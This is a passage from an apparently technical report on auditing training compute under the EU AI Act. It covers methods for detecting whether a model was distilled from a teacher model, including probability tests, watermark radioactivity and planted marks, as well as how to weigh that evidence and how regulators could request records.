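QwQ-32B is the most convincing case. Its reference is a closely related model, and R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate. The timing also makes distillation possible, since R1 came out in January 2025, between Alibaba's release of the preview in November 2024 and of QwQ-32B in March 2025. An auditor could reasonably ask Alibaba whether it used R1's outputs between those two releases. The answer might not affect the compute figure, since Alibaba could have used a public dataset of R1's outputs.

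The evidence about R1 is weaker because its reference is a smaller, older model from DeepSeek. Many things changed between the two, and learning from another company's model would be only one of them. R1's character signal was 0.94 nats, more than ten times that of the students known to have learned from o1. The researchers read this as a possible trace of o1, but an old reference that predicts special characters badly would also increase the signal, so its size isn't necessarily a sign of heavy distillation.

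The researchers had no suitable reference for GPT-OSS and used GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, mainly to show what happens without one. The ranking is hard to interpret. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview may have learned from o1, so GPT-OSS could resemble them because all three share a teacher. Its low rank doesn't rule out o1 as that teacher, because its hidden traces lower its score.

The character signal for GPT-OSS-120B was 0.83 nats with GPT-2 XL as the reference model but 0.32 nats with GPT-OSS-20B, so the result depends strongly on the reference. If OpenAI did use o1, its records should include the compute used for generation.

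The researchers call all three cases a preliminary exploration. They had validated the method only on students that learned from one teacher in the last stage of training, while a commercial model may have learned from several teachers at several stages. The candidates may also have learned from one another. None of the three results would justify changing a compute figure, though the first would be reason to ask the developer about it.

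### Three other approaches

Other methods test for different things and require different access, so an auditor's choice may depend on what the developer and the teacher model's provider will share.

| Method | Access to the student | Access to the teacher | Also needed | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models | Token probabilities | Answers | Query logs and a similar base model | Did the student learn from this teacher? |
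| Reference-based comparison | Probabilities for supplied text | Answers, with traces where the student learned from them | A checkpoint from before distillation | Which candidate was the teacher? |
| Synthetic inputs for image models | Weights | Outputs through an API | No training data | Which candidate was the teacher? |
| Token-probability deviation | Probabilities of its own output | None | Questions to test | Did the developer train on this question? |
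| Sentence tracing | Output and token probabilities | Token probabilities | The student from before distillation | Which sentences came from the teacher? |

In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*, Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied models that classify or generate images. Their method needs no earlier checkpoint. For a classifier, the auditor uses the student's weights to construct artificial images that the student classifies with confidence, runs each candidate teacher on them, and picks the teacher whose output probabilities are closest to the student's.

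With 100 artificial images, the best version of the method picked the right teacher from four candidates 89 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and from three candidates 79 per cent of the time on the larger ImageNet. For models that generate images from text, the auditor gives the student and the candidates an empty prompt and the same starting noise, then compares the pictures. This comparison identified the teacher of all ten public students, using 100 pictures each. A yes-or-no version was less reliable, with 86 per cent accuracy on 30 pairs of models, where always answering "no" would have scored 67 per cent.

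The method also depends on how heavily the developer relied on the teacher. In one experiment, Shi and colleagues varied how much weight the student's training gave to the teacher's outputs relative to the correct labels. When the teacher's outputs had less than half the weight, the student was sometimes no closer to its teacher than to an unrelated model with the same design. They suggest applying the method to language models in future work. This would require a new way to construct inputs, because the artificial images rely partly on statistics that image classifiers store in their weights and most language models don't.

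*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether a particular question was in the distillation data. The auditor doesn't need the teacher's answer. The student answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token, and the auditor checks the probability it assigned to each one. These probabilities tend to stay close to 1 if the student trained on the question, and to drop more often if it didn't.

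The score covers the first 300 tokens of the answer. For the $E$ tokens whose probability $p_i$ is below 1, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i}(1-p_i)^{0.6}.$$

Two tokens with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.80 give a score of about 0.22, while probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50 give about 0.46. A lower score suggests that the student has seen the question.

The method's best AUC was 0.918, for a 32-billion-parameter student trained on a dataset called S1. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the method detected 47 per cent of the training questions. On another dataset, S1.1, the AUC was only 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the student's size. A positive result doesn't identify the teacher, since the student could have learned the question from a textbook solution.

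An auditor could use this test on questions from a provider's logs. If the student seemed to have trained on a large share of them, that would help to close the gap between collecting a teacher's outputs and training on them. In principle, the auditor could even estimate the share. With the best results above, a flag on 24 per cent of the logged questions would suggest that the developer had trained on about half, because

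$$\frac{0.24 - 0.01}{0.47 - 0.01} = 0.5.$$

But the method's error rates differ so much between datasets that the auditor would first have to measure them for that particular student. Even then, the estimate would cover only questions the developer kept, and the provider's token count would be a better basis for the compute figure.

For each sentence in a distilled student's answers, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measures the average token probability under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. If these averages are, for example, 0.65 under the teacher, 0.30 under the original student and 0.70 under the distilled student, the method attributes the sentence to the teacher, because the teacher was much more likely to write it than the original student was. If the probabilities under the teacher and the original student are similar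 and the probability under the distilled student is much higher, the method labels the sentence "boosted", meaning that distillation strengthened a habit the student already had.

In three public distilled models, these two types together made up more than 70 per cent of sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach. The researchers wanted to understand why distillation works, so they assumed the teacher was already known. For one model that had several teachers, they ran the analysis with different ones. An auditor who used the wrong teacher could still find many "teacher" sentences, because any strong reasoning model might favour the same ones.

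Once other evidence has identified the teacher model, this method could show a regulator which passages reflect the teacher's influence. However, the share of such passages does not indicate the amount of training data, because a student model can learn its teacher's tendencies from a few hundred examples.

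## Looking for watermarks and other planted marks

The tests on writing style and token probabilities look for traces that a teacher leaves by accident. The teacher's owner can also plant a trace on purpose, usually a watermark, which is a pattern in the teacher's choice of tokens that only the holder of a secret key can detect. A student trained on watermarked text tends to pick up a faint version of the pattern, an effect researchers call radioactivity. Because the key holder knows the pattern, it can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance. Investigators testing for accidental traces have to estimate that rate from other models.

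### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known scheme in 2023. It works one token at a time:

1. The software takes the last few tokens of the text (the window) and combines them with the secret key to get a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list.
3. It raises the scores of the green tokens, so the teacher becomes more likely to choose one.
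4. It draws the next token and starts again, with a new window and therefore a new split.

Suppose the teacher has produced "The committee met on Monday to" and, without the watermark, would be equally likely to continue with "discuss" or "consider". If "discuss" is green after "Monday to", the teacher will probably produce that word. After "Tuesday to", "consider" might be green instead. Readers don't notice the watermark because the words it favours change with the preceding text.

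Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a text. The usual score is

$$z = \frac{g-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}},$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, $g$ is the number that are green, and $\gamma$ is the green share of the vocabulary. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over what chance would produce. The bottom is the standard deviation, or the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is green and 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green,

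$$z = \frac{5{,}200-5{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}} = \frac{200}{50} = 4.$$

Unmarked text would reach a score of 4 about 3 times in 100,000. In a text of 100 tokens, the same 52 per cent would give a score of 0.4, which is no evidence of a watermark. Detecting a faint watermark therefore takes a lot of text.

### How a student picks up the pattern

In watermarked text, green tokens follow each window more often than they otherwise would, so a student trained on that text learns to produce them more often after the same windows. This happens even if the student's developer doesn't know about the watermark.

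However, the student shows the bias only after windows that appeared in its marked training text, because the green list after "Monday to" has no relation to the one after "Tuesday to". If an auditor counts green tokens in arbitrary text from the student, most positions add only noise.

Repeated passages cause a worse problem, because the formula treats every token as a separate coin toss. Suppose an innocent student writes 9,600 different combinations of window and token, of which 4,800 are green, as chance predicts. It also writes one stock phrase 400 times, and the last token of that phrase happens to be green. The total is now 5,200 green tokens in 10,000, which gives the same score of 4 as before. Counting the phrase only once lowers the score to almost zero.

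The auditor also has to skip any window that already appeared in the student's prompt. If the prompt contains watermarked text, even a student that wasn't trained on watermarked text may copy green tokens from it.

### How much marked text leaves a trace

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) that an auditor can detect the inherited pattern in a language model. Their teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark used a two-token window and made a quarter of the vocabulary green at each step. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model of the same size on several mixtures containing between zero and 100 per cent watermarked data.

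They tested two kinds of access to the student. An auditor who can see the student's token probabilities feeds it watermarked text from the teacher and records which token it predicts at each position. This puts the student in the contexts where it is most likely to have learned the bias. An auditor who sees only written answers prompts the student and counts green tokens only after windows that occur in the teacher's watermarked text.

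The result also depends on whether the provider kept the answers it sent to the student's developer. The table gives the p-value, which is the chance that a student with no watermarked training text would score at least as high.

| Access to the student | Provider kept the answers it sent | Provider has only new watermarked text |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Below $10^{-30}$ with 1% marked data | Below $10^{-5}$ with 5% marked data |
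| Written answers only | Below $10^{-10}$ with 1% marked data | Below $10^{-5}$ with about 10% marked data |

The provider doesn't need to know exactly which answers the developer used, which would help if the developer had obtained them through resellers. With 5 per cent of the training data marked and access to token probabilities, the average p-value was about $10^{-6}$ even when only one in a thousand of the provider's logged answers had gone into the training set. When one in ten had, it was below $10^{-30}$.

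Testing through written answers takes more work. Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens from the student and could count 600,000 of them. The result also depends heavily on the counting rules. When they removed repeats but still counted windows copied from the prompt, students with no watermarked training data had an average p-value below $10^{-30}$. When they also excluded those windows, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a sound test should give.

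These p-values are much smaller than those from the tests on unmarked text, but they don't measure how much text the teacher generated. At 5 per cent, the student had trained on about 700,000 watermarked tokens, far too few to change a reported compute figure. An auditor also can't calculate the token count from the p-value, because the p-value depends on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). On identical data, raising the learning rate tenfold lowered the p-value from about $10^{-32}$ to $10^{-58}$.

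Longer windows also make the watermark much harder to detect in a student. With windows of one token, the p-value for a student trained entirely on watermarked text was about $10^{-44}$. With two tokens it was $10^{-10}$, and with four it was only 0.04, although the watermark in the original text was about equally easy to detect in all three cases. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token windows and $10^{18}$ four-token ones, so a student rarely sees the same long window twice. A provider could therefore choose a watermark that identifies its own text well but leaves almost no detectable trace in a student.

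The auditor should also test the kind of text that the developer probably collected. For a student model trained on watermarked English, the watermark test gave a p-value below $10^{-50}$ in English, but between about $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-2}$ in four other languages.

The developer is unlikely to notice the watermark from its student's performance. Sander and colleagues found no significant effect on benchmark scores, and *TextSeal* (2026) found none either. In *TextSeal*, students that learned from reasoning traces with one of three watermarks gained 10 to 15 percentage points on school mathematics problems, about as much as a student that learned from unmarked traces.

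### Marks in the teacher's weights

The schemes above apply the watermark in the software that draws each token. Anyone who runs the teacher on their own hardware can leave that software out, so these schemes don't help when the teacher was downloaded or stolen. Some researchers have therefore trained marks into the weights.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, use models with a mixture-of-experts design. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The owner secretly picks three experts and trains them to favour a fixed green list. To test a text, the owner runs it through its own copy of the model, finds the positions where the router chose a secret expert, and counts the green tokens that follow.

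Because the list never changes, some texts contain many green tokens for innocent reasons. The test corrects for this by using an unmarked copy of the model:

$$Z = \frac{H-\sum_t \mu_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \mu_t(1-\mu_t)}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of green tokens at the chosen positions, and $\mu_t$ is the total probability that the unmarked copy assigns to green tokens at position $t$. If $\mu_t$ equaled $\gamma$ everywhere, this score would equal the simpler one.

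For the distillation test, two marked teachers each continued 40,000 passages of web text, writing about 20 million tokens. The researchers fine-tuned a student on each set, using Llama 3 8B, which has no experts. The test flagged 79.2 per cent of one student's texts and 81.1 per cent of the other's, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 per cent for control students that had learned from unmarked copies of the same teachers.

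These are percentages of texts, not of models. An auditor can test many texts from one student, and 80 flagged texts in 100 would be far more than the one or two expected from a control. But the errors may not be independent, since a student that never trained on the teacher's text but often uses words on the fixed list would be flagged repeatedly. The experiment also used students trained only on the teacher's text, so it doesn't show how well the mark would survive if that text were mixed with other data.

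te Lintelo and colleagues list the standard green-list watermark as one that does not survive distillation, which seems to contradict Sander's results. The likely explanation is that they assume a thief who has the weights and has already switched the watermark off. The student then never sees any watermarked text. Sander's student learned from answers that the provider had watermarked before sending.

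A mark can also be in the meaning of a sentence. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROSE, a method that trains a teacher to organise its conclusions in particular ways when it answers questions on one subject. A secret template for mathematics might specify how the final sentence relates a calculation to its result, but not which words or numbers it uses. To test a suspected student, the teacher's owner asks it 100 ordinary questions on that subject, and another AI model judges whether each conclusion fits one of the templates.

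Other models sometimes use the same structures naturally. From unmarked models, the researchers put the rate at no more than 2.95 per cent of answers. They wanted at most one false accusation in a thousand, which gave a threshold of

$$100 \times 0.0295 + \sqrt{\frac{100}{2}\ln 1000} \approx 21.5,$$

rounded up to 22 hits.

They then trained students on 1,000 answers each from a marked 3-billion-parameter teacher. When 5 per cent of the questions, only 50 examples, were about mathematics, the marked subject, the student produced 57 hits in 100, well over the threshold. With larger shares, the number of hits levelled off at around 90, so it would be a poor guide to how much marked text the developer had used. With no mathematics questions, the test did not detect the mark.

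Five competing methods failed at every share. One of them, a green-list watermark limited to mathematics, may have needed more than 1,000 examples, since Sander's student models trained on 100,000. PROSE's result is impressive but comes from one small model. The threshold is also reliable only if the suspect model resembles the unmarked models that the researchers used to set it. Another developer's model that naturally ends its mathematics answers in the same way could exceed 22 hits without having trained on the teacher's outputs.

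Independent researchers have tried linking the mark to individual neurons in the teacher. When a chosen neuron is active, the marked teacher slightly raises the probability of some tokens and lowers that of others, according to a secret key. The researchers then test whether the student's probabilities shift in the same way, and compare the result with those for 1,000 random keys. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B and the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B.

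The mark was clear in a student that had learned from the teacher's full probabilities, but the result for a student that learned from text alone did not reach the researchers' threshold. The p-value for the text-only student was 0.012, or 0.035 after the researchers corrected for the unmarked teacher's behaviour. If a regulator screened 29 models that had not learned from the teacher, about one would be expected to have a p-value of 0.035 or lower by chance. The text-only result is more relevant because developers who query a closed teacher usually get text.

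*Radioactive Feedback* (2026) reports that a mark can pass from teacher to student even when the teacher only scores the student's answers, and that it can appear in the form of the student's answers and in how the student solves problems.

Later training can weaken or remove a planted mark, so a negative result doesn't show that a developer never used the teacher.

### The EU's duty to mark text

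These methods can help only if the teacher's owner added the mark before the developer collected the outputs. Until recently, few companies had a legal reason to do so. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to make their output, including text, identifiable by machine. The duty applies where marking is technically feasible, according to Free Press Journal, and systems already on the market have a transition period.

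The Act doesn't prescribe a particular watermark. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice on AI-generated content, and those that comply with it are presumed to meet the duty, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Anthropic counts around 190 signatories, including itself. Google is also a signatory, as Massin (2026) announced in July.

Lawmakers created the duty so that people could recognise AI content, not to catch distillation. A watermark could presumably satisfy it even if none of the pattern survived in a student model. Companies also differ in which outputs they watermark, and for distillation the important difference is whether they mark text sent through an API.

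| Provider | Where it marks text | Text sent through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Marked, including through cloud partners |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex, in the EU | Marked only if the customer opts in |
| Google | Gemini | Marked, according to a forum reply |

Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reported in October that OpenAI planned to watermark ChatGPT text in the EU and make watermarking optional for API users. This would do little against a developer that collects training data through the API, because it has no reason to opt in. The evidence that Google watermarks API text is thin. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply says that the text carries Google's SynthID watermark, correcting an earlier answer that it didn't. An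 auditor would want Google to confirm this.

Anthropic's coverage is the broadest of the three. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support text watermarks, including several from before August, though six of the older ones may not mark text reliably at unusual sampling settings. But on 14 August 2026, *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) still described the watermark as a feature of future models. The exchanges Anthropic attributed to Alibaba date from May to July, so a test for Claude's watermark would probably find nothing even if Alibaba trained on all of them.

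Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID, which, unlike a green list, leaves the teacher's probabilities alone and changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose each word. The key and the preceding words determine those numbers, so the same context tends to lead to the same choice, a pattern a student could learn. Sander and colleagues tested an earlier watermark from the same family and found it about as radioactive as the green list. How well this result applies to Claude depends partly on how many preceding words its watermark uses, which Anthropic describes only as "a few words".

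The watermark is also weaker on some subjects. It can't influence the choice of token where only one token is right, as in much computer code, and Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. The Alibaba campaign targeted software engineering, so the watermark would have been faint in much of what the campaign collected.

The main weakness of these watermarks for checking the compute figure is that they cover only closed services. Most developers that need trillions of tokens will run their own teacher model, and they can leave its output unmarked. Marks in the weights could cover downloaded teachers if the original owner planted them before release.

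### Testing without giving away the key

Anyone who holds the key can run the test but could also forge text that appears to come from the teacher, so the provider has good reason not to share it. But a regulator shouldn't have to rely on a provider's word about a competitor.

Several providers are building detectors for text their models wrote, not for models trained on that text. Anthropic offers regulators, researchers and some others a private preview of a detector that estimates whether Claude helped write a given text. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80 per cent of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1 per cent of unwatermarked ones. A student model inherits a much fainter pattern than the watermark in its teacher's text, and Sander and colleagues found that running the ordinary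 detector on a student's answers was ineffective.

A regulator could instead arrange a blind test:

1. The provider gives the regulator a hash of its key, so that it can't switch keys later.
2. The regulator gets new watermarked text from the provider and runs it through the suspected student and several control models.
3. It removes repeats, replaces the models' names with random labels, and sends the provider each model's predicted tokens with the windows before them.
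4. The provider returns the number of green tokens for each label.
5. The regulator calculates the scores and matches the labels to the models.

The provider never sees the student's weights or learns which label belongs to its competitor, and the developer never sees the key. For a watermark without green lists, the provider would return a total score instead of a count. The provider should return only totals, because someone who could ask about individual tokens would gradually reconstruct the green lists. The hash matters because a provider that tried 1,000 keys on an innocent student would expect one of them to give a p-value of about 0.001.

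The controls should include a student that the regulator knows has learned from watermarked text. If the provider's count misses that student, the test isn't working. The other controls should be clean models that are as similar to the suspect as possible. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) states the two requirements formally. For a small error $\epsilon$, the test should find the mark in a marked student with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, and in a clean one with probability at most $\epsilon$.

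The choice of innocent controls can change the result, especially for marks with a fixed green list. Te Lintelo and colleagues set a threshold that should have flagged about 1 per cent of innocent text, using only text from the unmarked teacher. For one model, it flagged 4.7 per cent of human text. They fixed this by adding human text, text from another model family and text from an innocent relative of the teacher to the controls. They also recommend adding distilled control students, because theirs were still flagged at a rate slightly above 1 per cent.

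### Innocent positives

Even a perfect test can lead to a wrong accusation, because it detects watermarked text in the training data but not how the developer got it. People post Claude's answers on websites, and other developers scrape those sites. A p-value of $10^{-10}$ makes chance an implausible explanation for the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the developer queried Claude or downloaded a public crawl. The compute figure depends on which it was, since publicly accessible synthetic data doesn't count towards it.

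As noted earlier, an estimated 24 per cent of crawled pages contain AI text. If AI wrote half the words on those pages, and one provider's models wrote a fifth of that AI text, those models would have written about 2.4 per cent of the crawl. Most of the text predates the marking duty. If future crawls had the same mix and the provider watermarked its models' text, the marked share would fall within the range where Sander and colleagues could detect radioactivity under some conditions. The comparison is rough because they fine-tuned a model on a small dataset, while a crawl is mostly used for pre-training.

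Some marked text will be people's own writing that Claude only edited or translated. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their drafts could end up with marked press releases. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) adds that the mark can appear on text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually changes too few words for the mark to register. That doesn't apply to translations, because Claude chooses every word in them.

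An auditor has a few ways to tell whether a model picked up a watermark from scraped web text or from deliberate distillation. One is to train a control model on a public crawl from the same months. If the control scores as high as the suspect model, scraped text is enough to explain the result. Another is to test the developer's saved checkpoints. A pattern that builds up slowly during pre-training fits scraped text, while one that appears suddenly during fine-tuning points to the dataset used at that stage.

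Providers could distinguish distillation from scraping much more clearly by using a separate watermark key for accounts they suspect of distillation. Text from those accounts would rarely reach the public web unless the developer published it, so scraping would be an unlikely explanation for a student model that carried that key's pattern. Anthropic now promises that its watermark contains nothing that could identify a customer. A key shared by thousands of suspected accounts wouldn't identify any one of them, but it would still sort customers into two groups. An honest customer wrongly placed in the suspected group might also publish text that another developer scrapes, which could make that developer look guilty of distillation.

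## Weighing the evidence and correcting the figure

No test on a student model is right every time, so an auditor needs to know how likely a positive result is to be true. This depends on the test's error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of audited models that learned from one of the candidate teachers.

### From a positive result to a probability

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, and 300 of them learned from a teacher on its list. It uses the method from *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, which detected 13 of 19 known students. With a threshold set on other teachers, the method also named a wrong teacher in 5 of the 19 cases where the real one was missing from the list. At those rates, the regulator would get these results:

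| | Learned from a listed teacher | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 205 | 184 | 389 |
| Negative | 95 | 516 | 611 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Only 205 of the 389 positives are correct, so a positive result means a 53 per cent chance that the model learned from a listed teacher.

The method made no false calls in 19 cases when its threshold came from students of the same teacher. Its true false-positive rate could still be well above zero, though. At a rate of 14.6 per cent, a run of 19 correct results would happen about one time in 20:

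$$(1-0.146)^{19} \approx 0.05.$$

The regulator would then get 102 false positives instead of 184, and 67 per cent of positives would be correct. This is a cautious reading of a good result, but 19 cases can't support a much bolder one. The 19 models are also related, because the researchers built them from four base models and three teachers. Every "clean" case was a student whose teacher the researchers had taken off the list, so nobody knows whether models with no teacher would produce more false positives or fewer.

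The base rate matters at least as much as the error rates.

| Base rate | Chance after a positive, 26% false-positive rate | Chance after a positive, 15% false-positive rate | Chance after a negative, 26% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 34% | 5% |
| 30% | 53% | 67% | 16% |
| 60% | 80% | 88% | 39% |

The 30 per cent is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real share. The share also depends on which teachers count. Large developers routinely distil their own models, so the share of models distilled from any teacher may be close to 100 per cent, while the share distilled from another company's undeclared model could be far lower. A regulator that screens every model on the market should expect a lower base rate than one that tests only models already under suspicion. An auditor would be more honest to publish the whole table than to pick one row.

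A negative result lowers the chance from 30 to 16 per cent on average, but the effect varies widely between teachers. The method missed most students of Llama 3.3 70B, so for a suspected teacher like that one, a negative result lowers the chance from 30 to 27 per cent at best. If the real teacher isn't on the list, a negative result provides no evidence about it.

Rawat and colleagues also report p-values, some below $10^{-26}$, but these cover a narrower risk than the 53 per cent figure does, namely that the leading candidate won only because of the particular prompts. The researchers warn that with about 200 prompts, even a negligible margin can differ significantly from zero, so they test whether the margin exceeds the calibrated threshold instead. But if the threshold is wrong for that teacher, more prompts make the wrong answer look more certain. All five false calls passed the significance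 test.

### Adding a second test

It is easier to combine tests using odds. A base rate of 30 per cent means odds of 3 to 7, and a positive result multiplies the odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here $0.684/0.263 = 2.6$. If a second test is equally good and its errors are independent of the first test's, another positive multiplies the odds by 2.6 again:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times 2.6\times 2.6 \approx 2.9,$$

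which is a 74 per cent chance.

The two tests are independent if the second is no more likely to flag an innocent model that the first wrongly flagged than to flag any other innocent model, and no more likely to miss a distilled model that the first missed than to miss any other distilled model. Suppose instead that the second test flags 90 per cent of the distilled models that the first detected, but also 80 per cent of the innocent models that the first wrongly flagged. A second positive then multiplies the odds of distillation by only 1.125, which raises the chance from 53 to 56 per cent.

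Tests on writing style and tests on token probabilities probably share many errors. AI text from the web can affect both, and so can a candidate list that includes a close relative of the real teacher but not the teacher itself. Requiring two sets of prompts to agree helps guard against odd prompts, but both sets use the same reference checkpoint, so a bad checkpoint can spoil both results. A watermark test should share fewer errors with the others because a model that wasn't trained on the teacher's text should match the secret key only by chance. A positive result could still mean that the developer scraped the teacher's text from public websites.

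Business records and tests on the model go wrong for different reasons. A provider might blame the wrong company for a reseller's traffic, but that mistake doesn't affect the probability the company's model assigns to the teacher's text. A provider's logs and a probability test that point to the same teacher are therefore stronger evidence than two tests on the model. But if the auditor tested the model because of the provider's accusation, it has presumably already used a higher base rate, and treating the accusation as further evidence would count the logs twice.

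An auditor also shouldn't multiply the compute by its probability. If there is a 53 per cent chance that a teacher used $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on the student's data, multiplying would give $6.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is wrong whether or not the developer used that teacher.

### A true detection that adds nothing

Correctly finding that a model was distilled can make little difference to its compute figure. For example, simplescaling says it trained the public model s1.1-32B on only 1,000 examples with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The reference-based test narrowly failed to detect the distillation.

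The miss would have cost a regulator nothing, because the training data is public. The model card from simplescaling names the dataset, s1K-1.1, and the project's notes, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *s1*, link to it on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A company in Chengdu, SenseArray, lists a tokenised version of it as the training data for a model of its own. Under the Commission's exclusion for publicly accessible synthetic data, R1's work on those 1,000 traces adds zero to the figure. (An auditor would still want the upload date, since the makers had the traces generated themselves.)

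Even if the traces had been private, they would have been too few to matter. In Rawat and colleagues' tests, R1's answers to questions from the same collection averaged about 5,100 words. Allowing a generous 10,000 tokens for each, and about 37 billion active parameters for R1, the traces took

$$2 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (1{,}000 \times 10{,}000) \approx 7.4 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP},$$

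less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold.

A different line of the model card says that s1.1-32B was built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so the compute that trained those weights counts toward its cumulative figure. Alibaba pre-trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens, which for 32 billion parameters comes to about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is more than four million times R1's contribution, and a search for teacher models wouldn't reveal it.

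### The teacher's teacher

If a developer trains model B on the outputs of model A, and then trains the student on private text from B, the student may inherit enough of A's habits that a test identifies A as the teacher. Two methods traced 12 public descendants of R1's distillations back to R1 itself, which suggests that this can happen in practice.

The counting rule covers the forward passes that generated the student's own training data, and B made those. If A has 400 billion active parameters and B has 40 billion, generating 15 trillion tokens with B took $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. An auditor who used A's size instead would get ten times as much. For the 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier examples, that error would raise the total from $3.9 \times 10^{24}$ to $1.47 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, past the threshold.

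The compute A used to generate B's training data counts toward B's figure. It counts toward the student's figure only if the student also started from B's weights, and even then the guidelines are unclear. Paragraph 121 says to include the "training compute" behind reused weights, but the Commission defines that term in two ways. The wider definition, which includes generation, seems more natural for calculating cumulative compute.

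Some student models have several teachers. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, another public model that Rawat and colleagues examined, was trained on code that R1, a large Qwen3 model and others wrote in response to prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. Naming only one of these models would be accurate but incomplete. An auditor who gets a clear match should treat it as identifying only a model family, check which models in that family existed at the time of training, and ask the developer which one it ran.

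### Which method answers which question

The compute figure depends on the answers to the five factual questions about use, teacher, access, tokens generated and tokens discarded. The table marks which of these questions can be answered from each kind of evidence when it works well.

| Evidence | Synthetic data used? | Which teacher? | Publicly accessible? | How much generated? | How much discarded? |
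|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yes | Often | Partly | No | No |
| Lineage records, checked against cluster logs | Yes | Yes | Yes, with upload dates | Yes | Yes |
| Provider logs | Shows collection, not training | Yes, for its own models | No | Yes, for its own models | Only with the student's dataset |
| Text tests | Clue | Clue | No | No | No |
| Probability tests | Good evidence | Good evidence, if listed | No | No | No |
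| Planted marks | Strong, if the text carried one | Strong | Rarely | No | No |

The three kinds of test on the model leave the last two columns empty. The tests are useful in practice for justifying a demand for records, so an auditor has to know when the law allows one.

### The order of steps under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, from its online edition of the Act, give the main powers. For a suspect compute figure, the steps would be:

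1. **Compare the documents.** The auditor sets the public summary beside the technical file and any notification. A "Yes" on synthetic data with a total based only on $6ND$ is enough reason to go on.
2. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for the technical file and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It has to give the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
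3. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model for compliance only if the information from the previous step is insufficient, and has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, first. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
4. **Request measures (Article 93).** The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its documentation duties, which would include correcting the compute figure. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
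5. **Fine the developer (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any developer with a turnover below €500 million, it is the €15 million.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the second, third or fourth step. The European Commission promises a staged and proportionate approach, and says that developers who do not join the Code of Practice may receive more requests for information and model access.

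This order suits a compute audit because the records come before the tests, but it also makes the wording of the request important. If an auditor asks only "Did you use synthetic data?", the answer will be a "yes" that is already in the public summary. The auditor would learn more by asking for the tokens each teacher generated and the tokens the developer kept, the scheduler's job history, the upload date of any dataset the developer calls public, and the checkpoints from before and after each stage of training.

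The information request should include checkpoints because the Commission's power to evaluate models may not cover them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details of evaluations and fines, and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It allows broad access to the model under evaluation, including its weights, source code, hosting infrastructure and whatever the developer's own employees can see. It doesn't mention earlier checkpoints or training clusters. The list isn't exhaustive, so the Commission could argue that it covers them, but a developer could dispute this.

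The same regulation lets the Commission require the developer to switch off logging during an evaluation. In a distillation test, this would stop the developer from seeing which teachers' texts the auditor tried. The Commission also has to consider whether an outside expert has worked for the developer or any other provider during at least the previous 12 months. Many experts in this field work for companies that own the suspected teachers, so a developer would have clear grounds to object to some of the best-qualified people.

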